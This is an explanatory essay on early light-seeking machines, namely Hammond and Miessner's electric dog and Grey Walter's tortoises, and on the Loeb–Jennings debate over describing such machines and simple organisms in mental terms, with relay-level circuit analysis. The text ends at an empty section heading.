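# Grey Walter's tortoises and Braitenberg's vehicles: simple machines that people described as having minds

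## Light-seeking animals, the electric dog and the question of what they feel

Grey Walter's tortoises were small battery-driven robots that steered by light and touch. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home with the help of his wife Vivian, and by December 1949 he was demonstrating them to journalists. In 1984 the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a set of imaginary vehicles whose sensors drive their wheels through a few wires. People have described both the robots and the vehicles as wanting things, fearing things and making decisions, although their mechanisms are simple enough to draw on one sheet of paper.

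In a long-exposure photograph from Walter's house, a lit candle on a tortoise's back traces the machine's path up to a bright light and then around it. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, matches the picture to a caption that Walter either wrote or approved, in which the creature goes round the light "at a respectful distance" and shows the moderation that classical philosophers recommended. In his book *The Living Brain* (1953), Walter also listed "curiosity" among the attributes that a model must have in some measure to act like an animal, along with exploration and free will "in the sense of unpredictability". Journalists used similar language. The BBC's newsreel commentator said that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries failed and so led "a much gayer life" than Elmer, and the writer of Time's *Paradise Lost* called the pair "happy beasties". Holland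 cautions that the trail in the photograph cannot show whether the tortoise turned aside because the light was too bright or only because its light cell had lost its aim.

People readily described these machines as having minds, perhaps because the machines had the beginnings of one. Or people may use such words too easily, in which case we should also trust the words less when we apply them to a moth or a dog. Biologists were arguing about this decades before Walter, mostly over animals too small to see without a microscope, and one of them brought a machine into the argument.

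### Light, feedback and competing goals

That argument centres on phototaxis, which is movement towards light (positive) or away from it (negative). A moth that flies into a flame shows positive phototaxis, and a full-grown blowfly larva that crawls away from a lamp shows the negative kind. Early authors wrote of "tropism" or "heliotropism" instead. They took the idea from botany, where Julius Sachs had studied the response of plants to light (Cordeschi 2002, *Chemical Machines and Action Systems*).

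A machine can produce phototaxis by feedback, in which the results of a system's action affect what it does next. In negative feedback, the action reduces the condition that triggered it. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold, and the resulting warmth turns it off. Walter compared his tortoise's approach to a light with a thermostat, because each correction of its course left a smaller error for the next one. In positive feedback, the action increases the condition that triggered it, as when the heat of an explosion sets off more of the explosive. Walter used this too. A knock on the tortoise's shell connected its amplifier's output back to the input, and the resulting oscillation made the machine butt and turn until it was clear of the obstacle.

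A thermostat has one goal and nothing to weigh it against. In a goal trade-off, how far a system pursues one goal depends on the state of another. Hydra, a freshwater relative of the sea anemones, makes such a trade-off. A very hungry Hydra swallows things it would otherwise reject, so its need for food changes how strictly it keeps out poor food. Walter intended something similar for his tortoises, which were to put up with glare when their batteries ran low.

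People may use mental words for such systems in very different ways. The BBC's commentator could say that Elsie ran home without predicting anything or believing that she had a home. Someone with a torch can use the thought "it wants the light" to predict that a machine will follow the beam round a table, and what that person believes about the machine doesn't affect whether the prediction succeeds. A child who thinks that the machine is sad when the torch goes out believes the words literally. How people use these words doesn't settle whether they are true. "Attribution of mind" here means describing a thing as wanting, fearing, choosing or feeling, whether or not the speaker believes the description. "Experience", which other writers call "consciousness" or "sentience", means that there is something it is like to be the system, such as feeling fear.

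The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the use of mental descriptions for prediction the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Applied to a thermostat, the stance attributes a belief that the room is cold and a desire that it be warmer. This correctly predicts that the thermostat will turn on the heating, though anyone who has seen the wiring could predict the same without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett also argued that having beliefs and desires more or less amounts to being reliably and richly predictable in this way. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the system feels anything. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991), a history of the mechanical models of mind of the 1930s, lists a cautious version of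 the stance among the assumptions behind artificial intelligence as a science of mind, namely that an observer may legitimately describe an artefact in mental terms, at least to predict and control it.

### The electric dog

In March 1912 John Hays Hammond Jr., an American inventor working on radio-controlled torpedoes, sent his engineer Benjamin Miessner a letter with a rough sketch of a wheeled machine that would follow a light. Hammond had been reading Jacques Loeb, a physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, on why moths fly into flames. According to Miessner's *On the Early History of Radio Guidance* (1964), the sketch showed two cells of selenium, a material that conducts electricity better in the light, behind an opaque partition like a pair of eyes. Each cell controlled an electromagnet, and the two magnets pulled a rear steering wheel in opposite directions. Miessner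 thought the design unworkable as drawn, because selenium cells required sensitive relays that could not switch enough current for the magnets. He and a mechanic, Joseph Broich, built a machine that he called quite different. The two men had fallen out over credit for this work, so Miessner's low opinion of Hammond's sketch may be biased, but he had no obvious motive to invent Loeb's influence on it.

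The finished machine was a box about 3 feet long, 1½ feet wide and a foot high, on three wheels, with two 5-inch lenses in front of the selenium cells. Miessner published an account of its steering in 1915, and Loeb (1918) reprinted it in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct*. Light on either cell started the driving motor, and light on only one cell also energised a magnet that turned the rear wheel. If a lamp stood ahead and to the left, so that light reached only the left cell, the box rolled forward and swung left until light reached the right cell as well. The magnet then released the wheel, and the box ran straight at the lamp. If someone carried the lamp to one side, one cell fell into shadow and the steering started again. If the lamp went out or got too far away, the relays opened and the box stopped. It could follow a hand-held torch around a room at about 3 feet a second,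 though it could not turn in a circle smaller than about 10 feet across. Another switch reversed the driving motor, so that the box backed away from the light.

The electric dog, as people came to know it, was thus a negative-feedback device. The error was the difference in light between its two sides, which it removed by turning. Miessner reported that the uninitiated found the performance "very uncanny". When Hammond later lent him the machine for lectures at Purdue University and in Chicago, newspapers across the United States wrote about it.

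The electric dog's intended use was military. A torpedo with the same apparatus would turn towards any searchlight the enemy trained on it. In *Radiodynamics*, Miessner (1916) foresaw a real "dog of war" without fear or heart, whose only purpose would be to overtake and kill whatever came within range of its senses (passage reproduced on the web page *Electric Dog*, 2007). He denied the machine feelings but gave it a purpose and senses in the same sentence, presumably to tell readers what it would do.

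### Loeb's argument from the machine

Loeb wanted to avoid all such words, for animals as much as for torpedoes. His theory starts from the fact that most animals have matching left and right halves. Light on an eye speeds up a chemical reaction there, and the effect travels through the nervous system to the muscles. When both eyes receive the same amount of light, the muscles on the two sides pull equally and the animal goes straight. In a light-seeking species, when one eye receives more, the muscles that turn the body towards the light contract more strongly, and the animal turns until both eyes receive the same amount again. Loeb called the result a forced movement. He wrote that the animal seems to a layman to show will and purpose, but in fact it has to go where its legs carry it.

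The theory made predictions that the everyday description does not. Loeb showed that light-seeking animals will leave sunlight for shade as long as both eyes remain equally lit, whereas an animal that loved light would stay in it. Certain insects with one blackened eye walk in circles, although an animal trying to reach a lamp should keep trying with one eye. Bradley Patten, whose measurements Loeb reported at length, let blowfly larvae crawl between two beams from opposite sides and recorded 2,500 trails. With equal beams they went straight on. When one beam was weaker by a quarter, they veered towards it by about 9 degrees on average, and when it was weaker by half, by about 20 degrees. Raising the total brightness fivefold made almost no difference to these angles. Saying that the larva dislikes light predicts the direction of the turn but not the angle.

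Loeb then turned to the electric dog. He wrote that the best proof of his view would be a machine that showed the same kind of volition or instinct as an animal going to the light, and Hammond had supplied one. Loeb cautiously concluded that there is no more reason to ascribe sensations of brightness, pleasure or curiosity to light-seeking lower animals than to the machine. Read strictly, this is a claim about evidence. Everyone grants that the machine feels nothing even though it goes to the lamp, so a moth's going to the lamp is not by itself a reason to think that the moth feels something.

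That much of the argument seems right, and it applies to any behaviour for which someone can build an unfeeling device. Loeb also argued that the machine supported his theory of how animals steer, since it had been built on that theory. This claimed too much, because a working model shows that one mechanism can produce a behaviour, but another mechanism may be able to produce it too. Hammond's sketch of the dog, with its two magnets pulling against each other, was close to Loeb's picture of opposed muscles, but Miessner's account of the finished dog has relays that switch the steering on or off. The dog therefore followed a lamp by a method somewhat different from the one Loeb attributed to moths.

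A larger gap lies between explaining the movement by a mechanism and concluding that nothing is felt, and Loeb had further arguments to bridge it. Forced movements also occur in people, for instance in Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, and he said that no pleasure or pain accompanies them. This shows that such turning does not need pleasure or pain to drive it, but not that the patient feels nothing, since people with Ménière's disease suffer severe giddiness. He also pointed to plants, which bend towards a window although hardly anyone supposes that they enjoy the light. This is a better argument than the electric dog because plants are alive. Finally, he wrote that we know nothing of the sensations of lower animals and cannot measure them, so "there is at present no place for them in science". This is defensible as a rule about method, but it gives no more support to the claim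 that the animals feel nothing than to the claim that they feel something.

### Jennings and the amoeba as large as a whale

Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had made that last point twelve years earlier. In the preface to *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, Jennings (1906) wrote that nobody can verify assertions about consciousness in animals, "whether affirmative or negative". He spent most of the book describing single-celled creatures in words that don't imply mental states.

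Jennings and Loeb disagreed first about how the creatures move. Jennings had already noted in *Reactions to Heat and Cold in the Ciliate Infusoria* (1904) that writers explained nearly all movement towards or away from a stimulus by saying that the stimulus makes the locomotor organs on one side of the body work harder than those on the other. He saw Paramecium, a slipper-shaped single cell, behave differently. When it meets water that is too hot or short of oxygen, it backs off, turns and sets out in a new direction, repeating this until it happens on better conditions. Jennings called this trial and error. Loeb thought the phrase anthropomorphic and doubted that anyone could put the idea into the language of physics. That objection now looks weak, because Walter's tortoise freed itself from furniture in much the same way, by repeatedly butting and turning, and its circuit can be described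 entirely in physical terms.

Jennings worried that scientists used one set of words for people and another for microbes, and then found a gulf between the two that might lie only in the words. So he asked what behaviour we observe when we apply a mental word to another creature, and whether microbes behave the same way. We speak of choice when an animal accepts some things and rejects others, mostly to its own benefit. Paramecium does this almost continuously, and Jennings remarked that it perhaps accepts useless or harmful things less often than people do. We speak of attention when a response to one stimulus blocks the response to another. A Paramecium touching a solid object does not react to heat that would drive away a free-swimming one. We speak of fear when an animal retreats from something harmless that usually comes before harm, as a sea urchin does when it raises its defences at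 a passing shadow.

After long study of the amoeba, Jennings was convinced that if it were large enough to be part of everyday life, people would at once attribute pleasure and pain, hunger and desire to it, "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". He thought this would also be useful. An amoeba hunts, and if it were as large as a whale, a person who thought of it as hungry might get out of its way in time, while a person who refused to think so might not. Even at its actual size, Jennings added, thinking of it this way helps an investigator predict what it will do next. His argument came six years before Miessner's electric dog and is very nearly the intentional stance, which Dennett named more than half a century later.

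Jennings wrote that such impressions do not demonstrate consciousness, however useful the description, and that no increase in objective knowledge could ever settle whether consciousness exists outside oneself. The example of the giant amoeba shows that our reluctance to call an amoeba hungry depends partly on its size, which has no obvious bearing on whether it feels hunger. It also weakens the case for experience in the animals that we do credit with minds, because it suggests that we apply the words wherever they are convenient.

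The electric dog is an awkward case for the test of usefulness. Jennings observed that we do not attribute consciousness to a stone because doing so would not help us deal with it. It does help with Miessner's box, since a person who thinks "it wants the torch" can lead it around a room. Loeb could fairly say that a test that a box with two light cells can pass is no test of feeling. Jennings could reply that he never offered it as one, and that the box passes only a small part of it. If Miessner's description is accurate, the box with its right lens covered should keep turning left and swing past the lamp instead of running up to it. Someone who thinks "it wants the light" would then predict the wrong movement, and only someone who knows about the cells and relays can say what will happen. The words "loves light" mislead in a similar way about Loeb's one-eyed insects. An observer can check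 in how many situations a mental description predicts behaviour correctly, and on Jennings's evidence such descriptions work in considerably more situations for the amoeba than for the box.

Loeb and Jennings differed over what besides behaviour counts as evidence of feeling. If outward behaviour is our only ground for ascribing feelings, Loeb was right to treat the moth and the machine alike. Jennings mentioned another possible ground. If people and the lower organisms are made of the same stuff, as most biologists held, then similar behaviour may be stronger evidence of feeling in an amoeba than in a box of relays. Loeb's plants are a good answer to this, since they too are our relatives and turn to the light. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, faced the same question with Walter's tortoises. In a passage that the web page *M. speculatrix* takes from the 1952 edition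 of his book, he wrote that most animal psychologists would call the machines' reactions to one another social behaviour if they found them in flesh and blood instead of brass and steel. This could be a complaint that people are prejudiced against machines, or a warning that we are easily persuaded by flesh and blood. Neither Loeb nor Jennings had an argument that decides between the two readings.

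The electric dog was a poor model of most of the behavior that had impressed Jennings. It had one sense and one response, so it had no competing responses. A Paramecium stops reacting to heat while it touches a solid object, which means it has at least two responses that compete. Walter's tortoises could sense touch as well as light, and they approached a moderate light but turned away from a bright one.

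## How Grey Walter's tortoises worked

Miessner's electric dog had two light cells side by side and steered by the difference in light between them. Walter gave each tortoise a single cell that kept turning, so that the cell pointed at each part of the room in succession. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to *The Living Brain*, wrote that a second cell would make the machine better as a missile but worse as an animal, because it would keep closer to its beam but would not explore, and somebody would first have to aim it roughly at the target.

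### The two-cell brain

Walter came from Kansas City, where his British father edited the Kansas City Star, and studied physiology at Cambridge. In 1935 he took up electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and in 1939 he became director of physiology at the new Burden Institute. Nearly all of his 174 publications there are about electroencephalography, so the tortoises were a sideline. Holland traces them to a wartime conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had asked Walter to help him analyse the aiming errors of air gunners. Target-seeking missiles and scanning devices were in the news, and Walter later wrote that the two ideas had combined in his mind into a plan for a machine that would behave like a very simple animal. A motorcycle accident in 1970 effectively ended his career, and he died in 1977.

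Grey Walter wanted to build a working model of the brain but could not copy it cell for cell. By his count the brain had ten thousand million cells, and a machine with that many components would have been too big and too expensive, and would have used too much power. So he asked whether the brain's abilities might depend less on the number of its cells than on how richly they are connected. He calculated that a thousand elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways, enough to give any creature a different response to every situation it could meet. A simple count gives roughly the same figure, since a thousand elements make 999,000 ordered pairs, each either connected or not, and 2^999,000 is roughly 10^300,000.

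Walter then asked how many ways of behaving a creature would have if its brain had only two cells, A and B, and counted seven. If neither cell is active, the creature does nothing. If only A is active, it shows behaviour a, and if only B is active, behaviour b. If both are active independently, the two behaviours mix. If A drives B, the creature shows b under A's control, and if B drives A, it shows a under B's control. If each drives the other, a and b alternate. Before describing any machine, Walter noted that someone watching the creature could recognise the first four states, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the last three, "as it were, dissecting out the arrows".

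Walter also set conditions for a good model of something mysterious in *The Living Brain*. Winfield (2024) quotes them in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. Several features of the mystery must already be known, and the model must reproduce them with the absolute minimum of working parts. It must also produce features that the builder did not put in, either as predictions or as unexpected combinations. This last condition helps explain why Walter was so interested in anything the tortoises did that he had not planned.

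### Elmer, Elsie and the six machines of 1951

Walter built Elmer and Elsie between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to Holland's *The Grey Walter Online Archive* at the University of the West of England in Bristol. His son Nicolas remembered discussing his father's work with him in the spring of 1948 and hearing nothing about robots. In December 1949 the Daily Express reported that Elmer was more than a year old. But in the Otago Daily Times' *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*, printed on 28 February 1948, a correspondent in London reported that Walter had already made a toy tortoise. It supposedly had microphones and instruments for measuring temperature, which Elmer and Elsie lacked, so Walter may have built an earlier machine or told a reporter about one he hoped to build.

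The first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, were unreliable and needed frequent attention. Early in 1951 Walter's technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, designed and built six sturdier ones, and three of them were shown that summer at the Festival of Britain, a national exhibition. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba’s Ancestor* counts Elmer and Elsie among Warren's six, but Walter had shown them to the press more than a year before Warren's machines existed, and he seems to have dismantled them in 1951. The website *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) describes what happened to Warren's six. A buyer took the three Festival machines to Australia, where a fire destroyed two, and the third is now in the Smithsonian's collection. Two others went to exhibitors and apparently never came back, and the sixth was Walter's own.

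Walter's publications did not give enough detail to work out exactly how the circuit produced each behaviour. Around 1960 he typed notes for people who had just received a tortoise and wanted to demonstrate it, and Holland published them in full. In these notes Walter named the four patterns of behaviour E, P, N and O. Together with the appendix and a circuit diagram for the 1951 machines, the notes let readers follow the tortoise's behaviour relay by relay.

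### One light cell, two valves and two relays

A tortoise has three wheels, and only the front one has a motor. This wheel sits at the bottom of a vertical spindle with the photoelectric cell at the top, so the cell always faces the same way as the wheel. A second motor turns the spindle in full circles, always in the same direction. A shroud keeps light from the sides and from ceiling lamps off the cell. The shell hangs over the mechanism on a rubber mount. When a touch or a slope shifts the shell far enough, a stick meets a ring and closes a switch. The cogs in the first machine came from old clocks and gas meters.

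Two valves, or vacuum tubes, amplify the signal from the cell. In a valve, a small voltage on an electrode called the grid controls a much larger current. The current from each valve runs through the coil of a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet, and the relay closes when the current is strong enough.

Each relay powers the driving motor when closed and the steering motor when open. Relay 2 delivers full power, and relay 1 delivers about half because its current first passes through a pilot lamp and a resistor. When both relays are closed, both power the driving motor, and the direct supply from relay 2 bypasses the lamp, which goes out. The lamp is therefore lit whenever the steering motor is running. If both relays were open, the tortoise would steer without driving, but none of Walter's four patterns uses that combination.

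In the dark, the first valve passes its full current, which holds relay 1 closed. This current also keeps the valve's output voltage low. That voltage controls the second valve, which therefore passes little current and leaves relay 2 open. When light falls on the cell, the first valve's current drops, its output voltage rises and the second valve's current grows. Because the second valve adds its own amplification, moderate light is enough to close relay 2. Relay 1 opens only when much stronger light cuts the first valve's current further. The machine therefore has two thresholds for the light at the cell. As long as nothing touches the shell, it explores when the light is below the lower threshold, approaches the light when it is between the two, and turns away when it is above the upper one.

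### The four patterns

In pattern E, exploration, relay 1 is closed and relay 2 is open. The driving motor runs at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the front wheel pulls the machine along slowly while swinging round and round. The path is cycloidal, like the line traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. Walter called the turning of the cell "scanning". Without a light, the pattern continues indefinitely.

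Pattern P, the approach to a moderate light, begins when the cell swings onto a lamp and relay 2 closes. The steering motor stops, leaving the wheel at its current angle, and the driving motor goes to full speed. If the lamp is straight ahead, the tortoise runs straight at it. Usually the lamp is off to one side, and the fixed wheel takes the machine along a curve. If the wheel has stopped at 30 degrees to the left, for example, the body swings left as the tortoise rolls, and the cell swings with it until it points too far left to detect the lamp. Relay 2 then opens and scanning starts again, and the cell may need almost a full turn to find the lamp. The body now faces more nearly towards the lamp, so the wheel stops at a smaller angle.

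Each loss of the light therefore improves the aim, and the runs also get longer because of the tricycle's geometry. Walter recommended about six inches between the front wheel and the rear ones. At that distance, a front wheel fixed at 30 degrees turns the body by nearly 5 degrees for every inch it rolls, while one fixed at 10 degrees turns it by less than 2. If the cell loses the lamp after the same amount of swing each time, the second run is almost three times as long as the first. Walter admitted that the process often looks clumsy, because the cell seems to veer away from the light that the machine is approaching.

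Holland recognises both patterns in another of Walter's long-exposure photographs, in which the candle and Elsie's pilot lamp each left a trail. The lamp's faint trail makes about five cycloidal loops, then runs straight for about one body length, presumably because the cell had caught the light in the hutch. After two more loops, it makes a long straight run towards the hutch.

The wiring between the two valves helps the tortoise approach distant lamps. The first valve's output reaches the second through both a direct connection, which passes on steady signals, and a capacitor, which passes on only changes. When the cell sweeps across a faint light, the sudden change gets through the capacitor and briefly closes relay 2, and the tortoise moves a little towards the lamp before scanning resumes. With each sweep the light is slightly stronger and the relay stays closed a little longer, until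 near the lamp the direct connection is enough to hold it closed. Walter compared this with living things, which adapt to faint stimuli but go on responding to intense ones. He also wrote that small signals are differentiated and large ones integrated. This is right for the small signals, but "integrated" is a loose description of the large ones, because the direct connection passes on the present level of light and does not add it up over time.

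The light reaching the cell from a small lamp varies inversely with the square of the distance, so it grows quickly as the tortoise approaches. In Walter's example, a lamp just bright enough to close relay 2 from four feet away is four times as bright at two feet. If relay 1 needed sixteen times as much light as relay 2, it would open at one foot, and pattern N, the turn away from bright light, would start there. Relay 2 is still closed and keeps the driving motor at full speed, while relay 1 now feeds the steering motor at half speed, so the tortoise swerves smoothly off its line. The swerve soon turns the cell away from the lamp, and the relays go back to pattern E. On paper, the tortoise's famous moderation comes from relay 1 needing more light than relay 2. Holland's caution about the candle trail applies here too, so the photographs cannot confirm this.

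Pattern O is obstacle avoidance. When something pushes the shell aside, the switch connects the second valve's output back to the first valve's grid through another capacitor. Each valve turns a rise at its input into a larger fall at its output, so the two together turn a rise into a much larger rise. Returning this to the first valve creates positive feedback, which drives the signal to its limit. The capacitor cannot hold it there, so the signal swings to the opposite limit, and the amplifier oscillates about once a second.

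The oscillation switches the relays back and forth between two settings. In the first, the tortoise steers at full power and drives at half, as it does in the dark. In the second, it drives at full power and steers at half, as it does in front of a dazzling lamp. Walter chose the components so that the first setting takes about a third of the time and the second about two thirds, which gave the machine a fair chance of getting round an obstacle or through a gap. The driving motor has no reverse, but the tortoise can still back away because the steering motor turns the front wheel until it pulls the other way. When the shell swings free, the circuit completes one more oscillation, which moves the machine a little further from the obstacle.

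| Pattern | Trigger | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, exploring | Little or no light at the cell | Closed | Open | Half speed | Full speed | Slow cycloidal loops |
| P, approaching | Moderate light | Closed | Closed | Full speed | Off | Straight or gently curving run |
| N, turning away | Bright light | Open | Closed | Full speed | Half speed | Smooth swerve off the line |
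| O, clearing obstacles | Touch or slope that shifts the shell | Alternates | Alternates, opposite to relay 1 | Half and full speed by turns | Full and half speed by turns | Repeated butting and turning |

### Prepotence without comparison

Walter called pattern O prepotent over P and N, meaning that it suppresses either of them when they are triggered together. This happens because the machine has only two valves and uses them both to respond to light and to avoid obstacles. While the shell is out of place, the valves form an oscillating circuit, which doesn't work as an amplifier, so the light cannot steer the machine. An onlooker might say that the tortoise puts its safety before its wish for light, but no part of the circuit registers how attractive the lamp is or how serious the obstacle. A much brighter lamp would not draw the tortoise away from a wall, and a box that only just trips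 the switch suppresses the approach to the light as completely as the wall does.

This is not a goal trade-off like the one a hungry Hydra makes. Walter could have given the tortoise a trade-off between light and obstacles by making the switch harder to close in strong light, so that the machine pushed harder to reach a brighter lamp. The patterns P and N do not compete either, because they are responses to different amounts of light, and the cell cannot register moderate and dazzling light at the same moment. Walter did expect the battery's charge to shift the upper threshold, and his recharging scheme depended on this.

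The separation of light and touch has one small exception. In his notes Walter wrote that a tortoise in difficulties is quite blind to outside information, but in the earlier appendix he had described an effect of light on pattern O. Light on the cell shortens the timing of the feedback, so a tortoise that hits something near a lamp goes through its movements faster than one that hits something in the dark. A spectator could easily take this haste for eagerness to reach the lamp. The movements speed up because light lowers the cell's electrical resistance, which changes how fast a capacitor charges. Light affects only their speed, not whether the tortoise deals with the obstacle first.

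Pattern O suppresses the approach to the lamp for a few seconds, but it also makes the approach more likely to succeed by clearing the way. If light, low objects are scattered on the floor, the tortoise butts them aside on its way to the lamp and again as it wanders off, and in time it may push them up against the wall. Walter remarked that this tidying "looks very sensible" but arises from the interaction of elementary reflexes.

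Two of Walter's seven states are recognisable in the finished machine. Normally the first valve drives the second. During contact with an obstacle (pattern O), each valve drives the other, which produces the alternating behaviour he had listed as the seventh state. Winfield suggests that the two valves amount to what engineers would now call a recurrent neural network, in which outputs feed back into inputs. The comparison fits pattern O best, because in the other patterns the signal between the valves runs only one way.

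The tortoise is a rather weak test of Walter's hypothesis about the brain. He did not compare it with a machine that had more elements and fewer connections, so nobody can say how much of its behaviour came from rich connection. Much of the variety comes from outside the valves. Because of how the wheels are arranged, the same pattern P produces a different path from every starting angle, and the furniture changes the path further. The relays also produce part of the behaviour, although Walter left them out when he counted two nerve cells. The tortoise does support a more modest conclusion, which matters more for what people said about it. Someone who watches a complicated path across a floor cannot tell from it how many parts are producing the movement, and is likely to guess far too many.

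### One run, from the dark to the lamp

Suppose a tortoise starts in a dark room, ten feet from a 40-watt lamp on the floor. Halfway to the lamp is a heavy box, low enough for the light to pass over it and reach the cell. Suppose also that the lamp can hold relay 2 closed from four feet away and open relay 1 from one foot away.

The tortoise begins in pattern E, with relay 1 closed and relay 2 open, and moves in slow loops. On one turn, the cell sweeps past the lamp. The change in light sends a signal through the capacitor that closes relay 2, so the steering stops and the machine moves quickly forward for a moment. Then the signal fades, relay 2 opens and the loops resume. This happens several times, with longer dashes as the tortoise nears the lamp. So far, an onlooker might see an animal that notices something, forgets it and notices it again.

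When the shell hits the box, the switch closes and the relays begin to alternate about once a second. The lamp still shines on the cell, but its position no longer affects the machine's movements. The tortoise pushes, turns, backs off and pushes again, meeting the box at a slightly different place each time, until it slides past a corner. The shell then swings back, the circuit completes its last oscillation, and the valves work as an amplifier again.

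At this point the wheel may be facing in any direction. The relays are in the setting for pattern E, and the cell turns until it points at the lamp. The tortoise has no record of where the lamp was before the collision. Within four feet of the lamp, the direct connection is strong enough to keep relay 2 closed for as long as the cell points at the lamp, so the tortoise now makes longer and straighter runs and scans again whenever it loses its aim. About a foot from the lamp, relay 1 opens and the tortoise swerves at full speed. The cell loses the lamp, the scan finds it again, and the tortoise approaches again. It keeps circling the lamp in this way, although nothing in the circuit represents a circle or a preferred distance.

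Walter photographed Elsie making a similar run. The unpublished manuscript that contains the caption about moderation titles this picture "Discernment" and describes the creature as devoting itself to getting round the obstacle, of which it keeps a short memory, before going on to its goal. Holland found four or five forward and backward movements at the obstacle in the trail, but he could not rule out that some of the forward ones were approaches to the light. He also found no clear sign of the memory, which in the circuit is just the one extra oscillation. He doubts that the circling at the end involves pattern N, because the goal was a candle and probably too dim to open relay 1. Elsie may have been bumping into the candle's support. Winfield reproduces what appears to be the same photograph as a demonstration of both attraction to light and avoidance of it, but the trail is not enough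 evidence for both.

### The surviving tortoise and its replicas

Walter's own tortoise from the 1951 batch passed to his son Nicolas, who kept it in the basement of his London house. According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, Holland found it there in 1995, still packed inside its hutch, after months of searching. He restored it to working order, but it was too fragile for long experiments, so he and his colleagues decided to copy it. UWE says the copies, Ninja and Amy, were built between May and July 1995, while Holland's later paper gives 1996. Winfield credits the work to Ian Horsfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Warren, who still worked at the Burden Institute, supplied original records and spare parts, including 1951 shells that he had been using to protect plants in his garden. Holland says the original is on display at the Science Museum in London,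 but according to the University of Bristol, the original stayed in Bristol and the museum has a replica.

Holland described some of the project's findings in a 1996 conference paper, and UWE states that the copies accurately reproduce the behaviour first seen almost fifty years earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit in the diagram can produce Walter's patterns of behaviour in a real machine. It is weaker evidence about Elmer and Elsie, the tortoises in the photographs, because the builders copied one of Warren's improved machines and had few records of how Walter built the first pair. They also fitted modern motors because the originals had needed constant skilled maintenance, so the copies are probably more dependable than anything Walter showed to the press. According to Holland, one tortoise's obstacle response did not work at all in the BBC's film of Elmer and Elsie.

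According to the notes on the circuit in *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, nobody has seen the restored machine or either replica tolerate glare when its battery was weak.

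## Competing goals in the tortoises: recharging and the so-called neurosis

Walter wanted the tortoises to tolerate glare so that they could recharge. The name Elsie comes from a phrase that includes "Light-Sensitive with Internal and External stability". Holland explains that by internal stability Walter meant that a tortoise would keep its battery charge within limits. It would avoid the bright lamp in its hutch when its battery was full, and go in and recharge when the battery was weak. Elsewhere in the design, one behavior pattern simply suppresses another. Here, the battery's charge was meant to change how readily the tortoise avoided glare, which would make this a trade-off between goals.

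### How a weak battery was to bring the tortoise home

A tortoise has a 45-volt battery that supplies the main current of the valves, and a rechargeable 6-volt accumulator that runs the motors and heats the filaments the valves need to pass current. The accumulator also supplies the voltage that the light cell applies to the first valve's grid. According to Walter, light could change this voltage by only about 4 volts. As the accumulator runs down, the valves amplify less, so the same light changes the first valve's current less. Relay 1 opens, and starts the turn away from bright light (pattern N), only when light has cut that current far enough. A lamp that opens relay 1 when the accumulator is full may therefore fail to open it when the accumulator is low.

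Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger in the hutch. The lamp would repel a freshly charged tortoise, which would stay outside. Once the charge was low enough, the tortoise would run up to the lamp and into the hutch. The French cybernetician Pierre de Latil described the next step in *Thinking by Machine*. Contact with the charger worked a relay that disconnected the accumulator from the motors, so the machine stopped and charged. When the accumulator reached 7 volts, the relay reconnected the motors. The relay apparently had two coils. The charging current in one kept the motors off, and as that current fell and the voltage rose, the other switched them back on. By then the amplifier had its full gain again, so the lamp would repel the tortoise and it would leave.

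To see how far the gain has to fall, suppose, with invented numbers, that the hutch lamp gives the cell 100 units of light from one foot away. Light falls with the square of the distance, so at *d* feet the cell receives 100/*d*² units. If relay 1 opens at 25 units when the battery is full, the tortoise turns away two feet from the lamp, because 100/2² is 25. If the first valve's gain drops to a fraction *g* of its full value, the light has to be 1/*g* times as strong to open the relay, and the turning distance shrinks to 2√*g* feet.

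If the charger's contacts catch the tortoise when its cell is 15 inches from the lamp, a tortoise at full gain never reaches them, because it turns away at 24 inches. At 64 per cent of full gain it turns away at about 19 inches, which is still too far out. At 36 per cent it turns away at about 14 inches, so it touches the contacts before the lamp can repel it. When the battery is full again, the cell, still 15 inches from the lamp, receives 64 units, well over the 25 that open relay 1, and the tortoise swerves away. Because the turning distance varies with the square root of the gain, the gain has to fall by about three fifths to bring the tortoise nine inches closer. Walter would have had to place the lamp and the contacts with some care, or else let the battery run very low.

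A weak battery also makes the hutch harder to find. Relay 2, which starts the approach to a light, responds to the signal after both valves have amplified it. If each valve loses the same share of its gain, relay 2 loses sensitivity twice over, and the distance from which the lamp can keep the tortoise on course shrinks in proportion to *g*. The example below assumes that this distance is 10 feet with a full battery.

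| Gain of each valve | Light that opens relay 1 | Tortoise turns away at | Lamp holds the tortoise's course from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 units | 24 inches | 10 feet |
| 64% | 39 units | 19 inches | 6.4 feet |
| 36% | 69 units | 14 inches | 3.6 feet |

So the tortoise that is ready to enter the hutch can detect it only from close by. Walter's capacitor, which passes on sudden changes in light, would extend these distances a little, but it feeds the same weakened valves.

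All this requires a change in only the battery's voltage. No part of the tortoise measures that voltage to decide where to go. The voltage affects the amplifier because the battery powers it, and Holland calls the effect a quirk of the circuitry. The charging relay did respond to the battery's state, releasing the tortoise at 7 volts, so Walter's design had a signal for a full battery but none for an empty one.

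### Whether Elsie ever recharged itself

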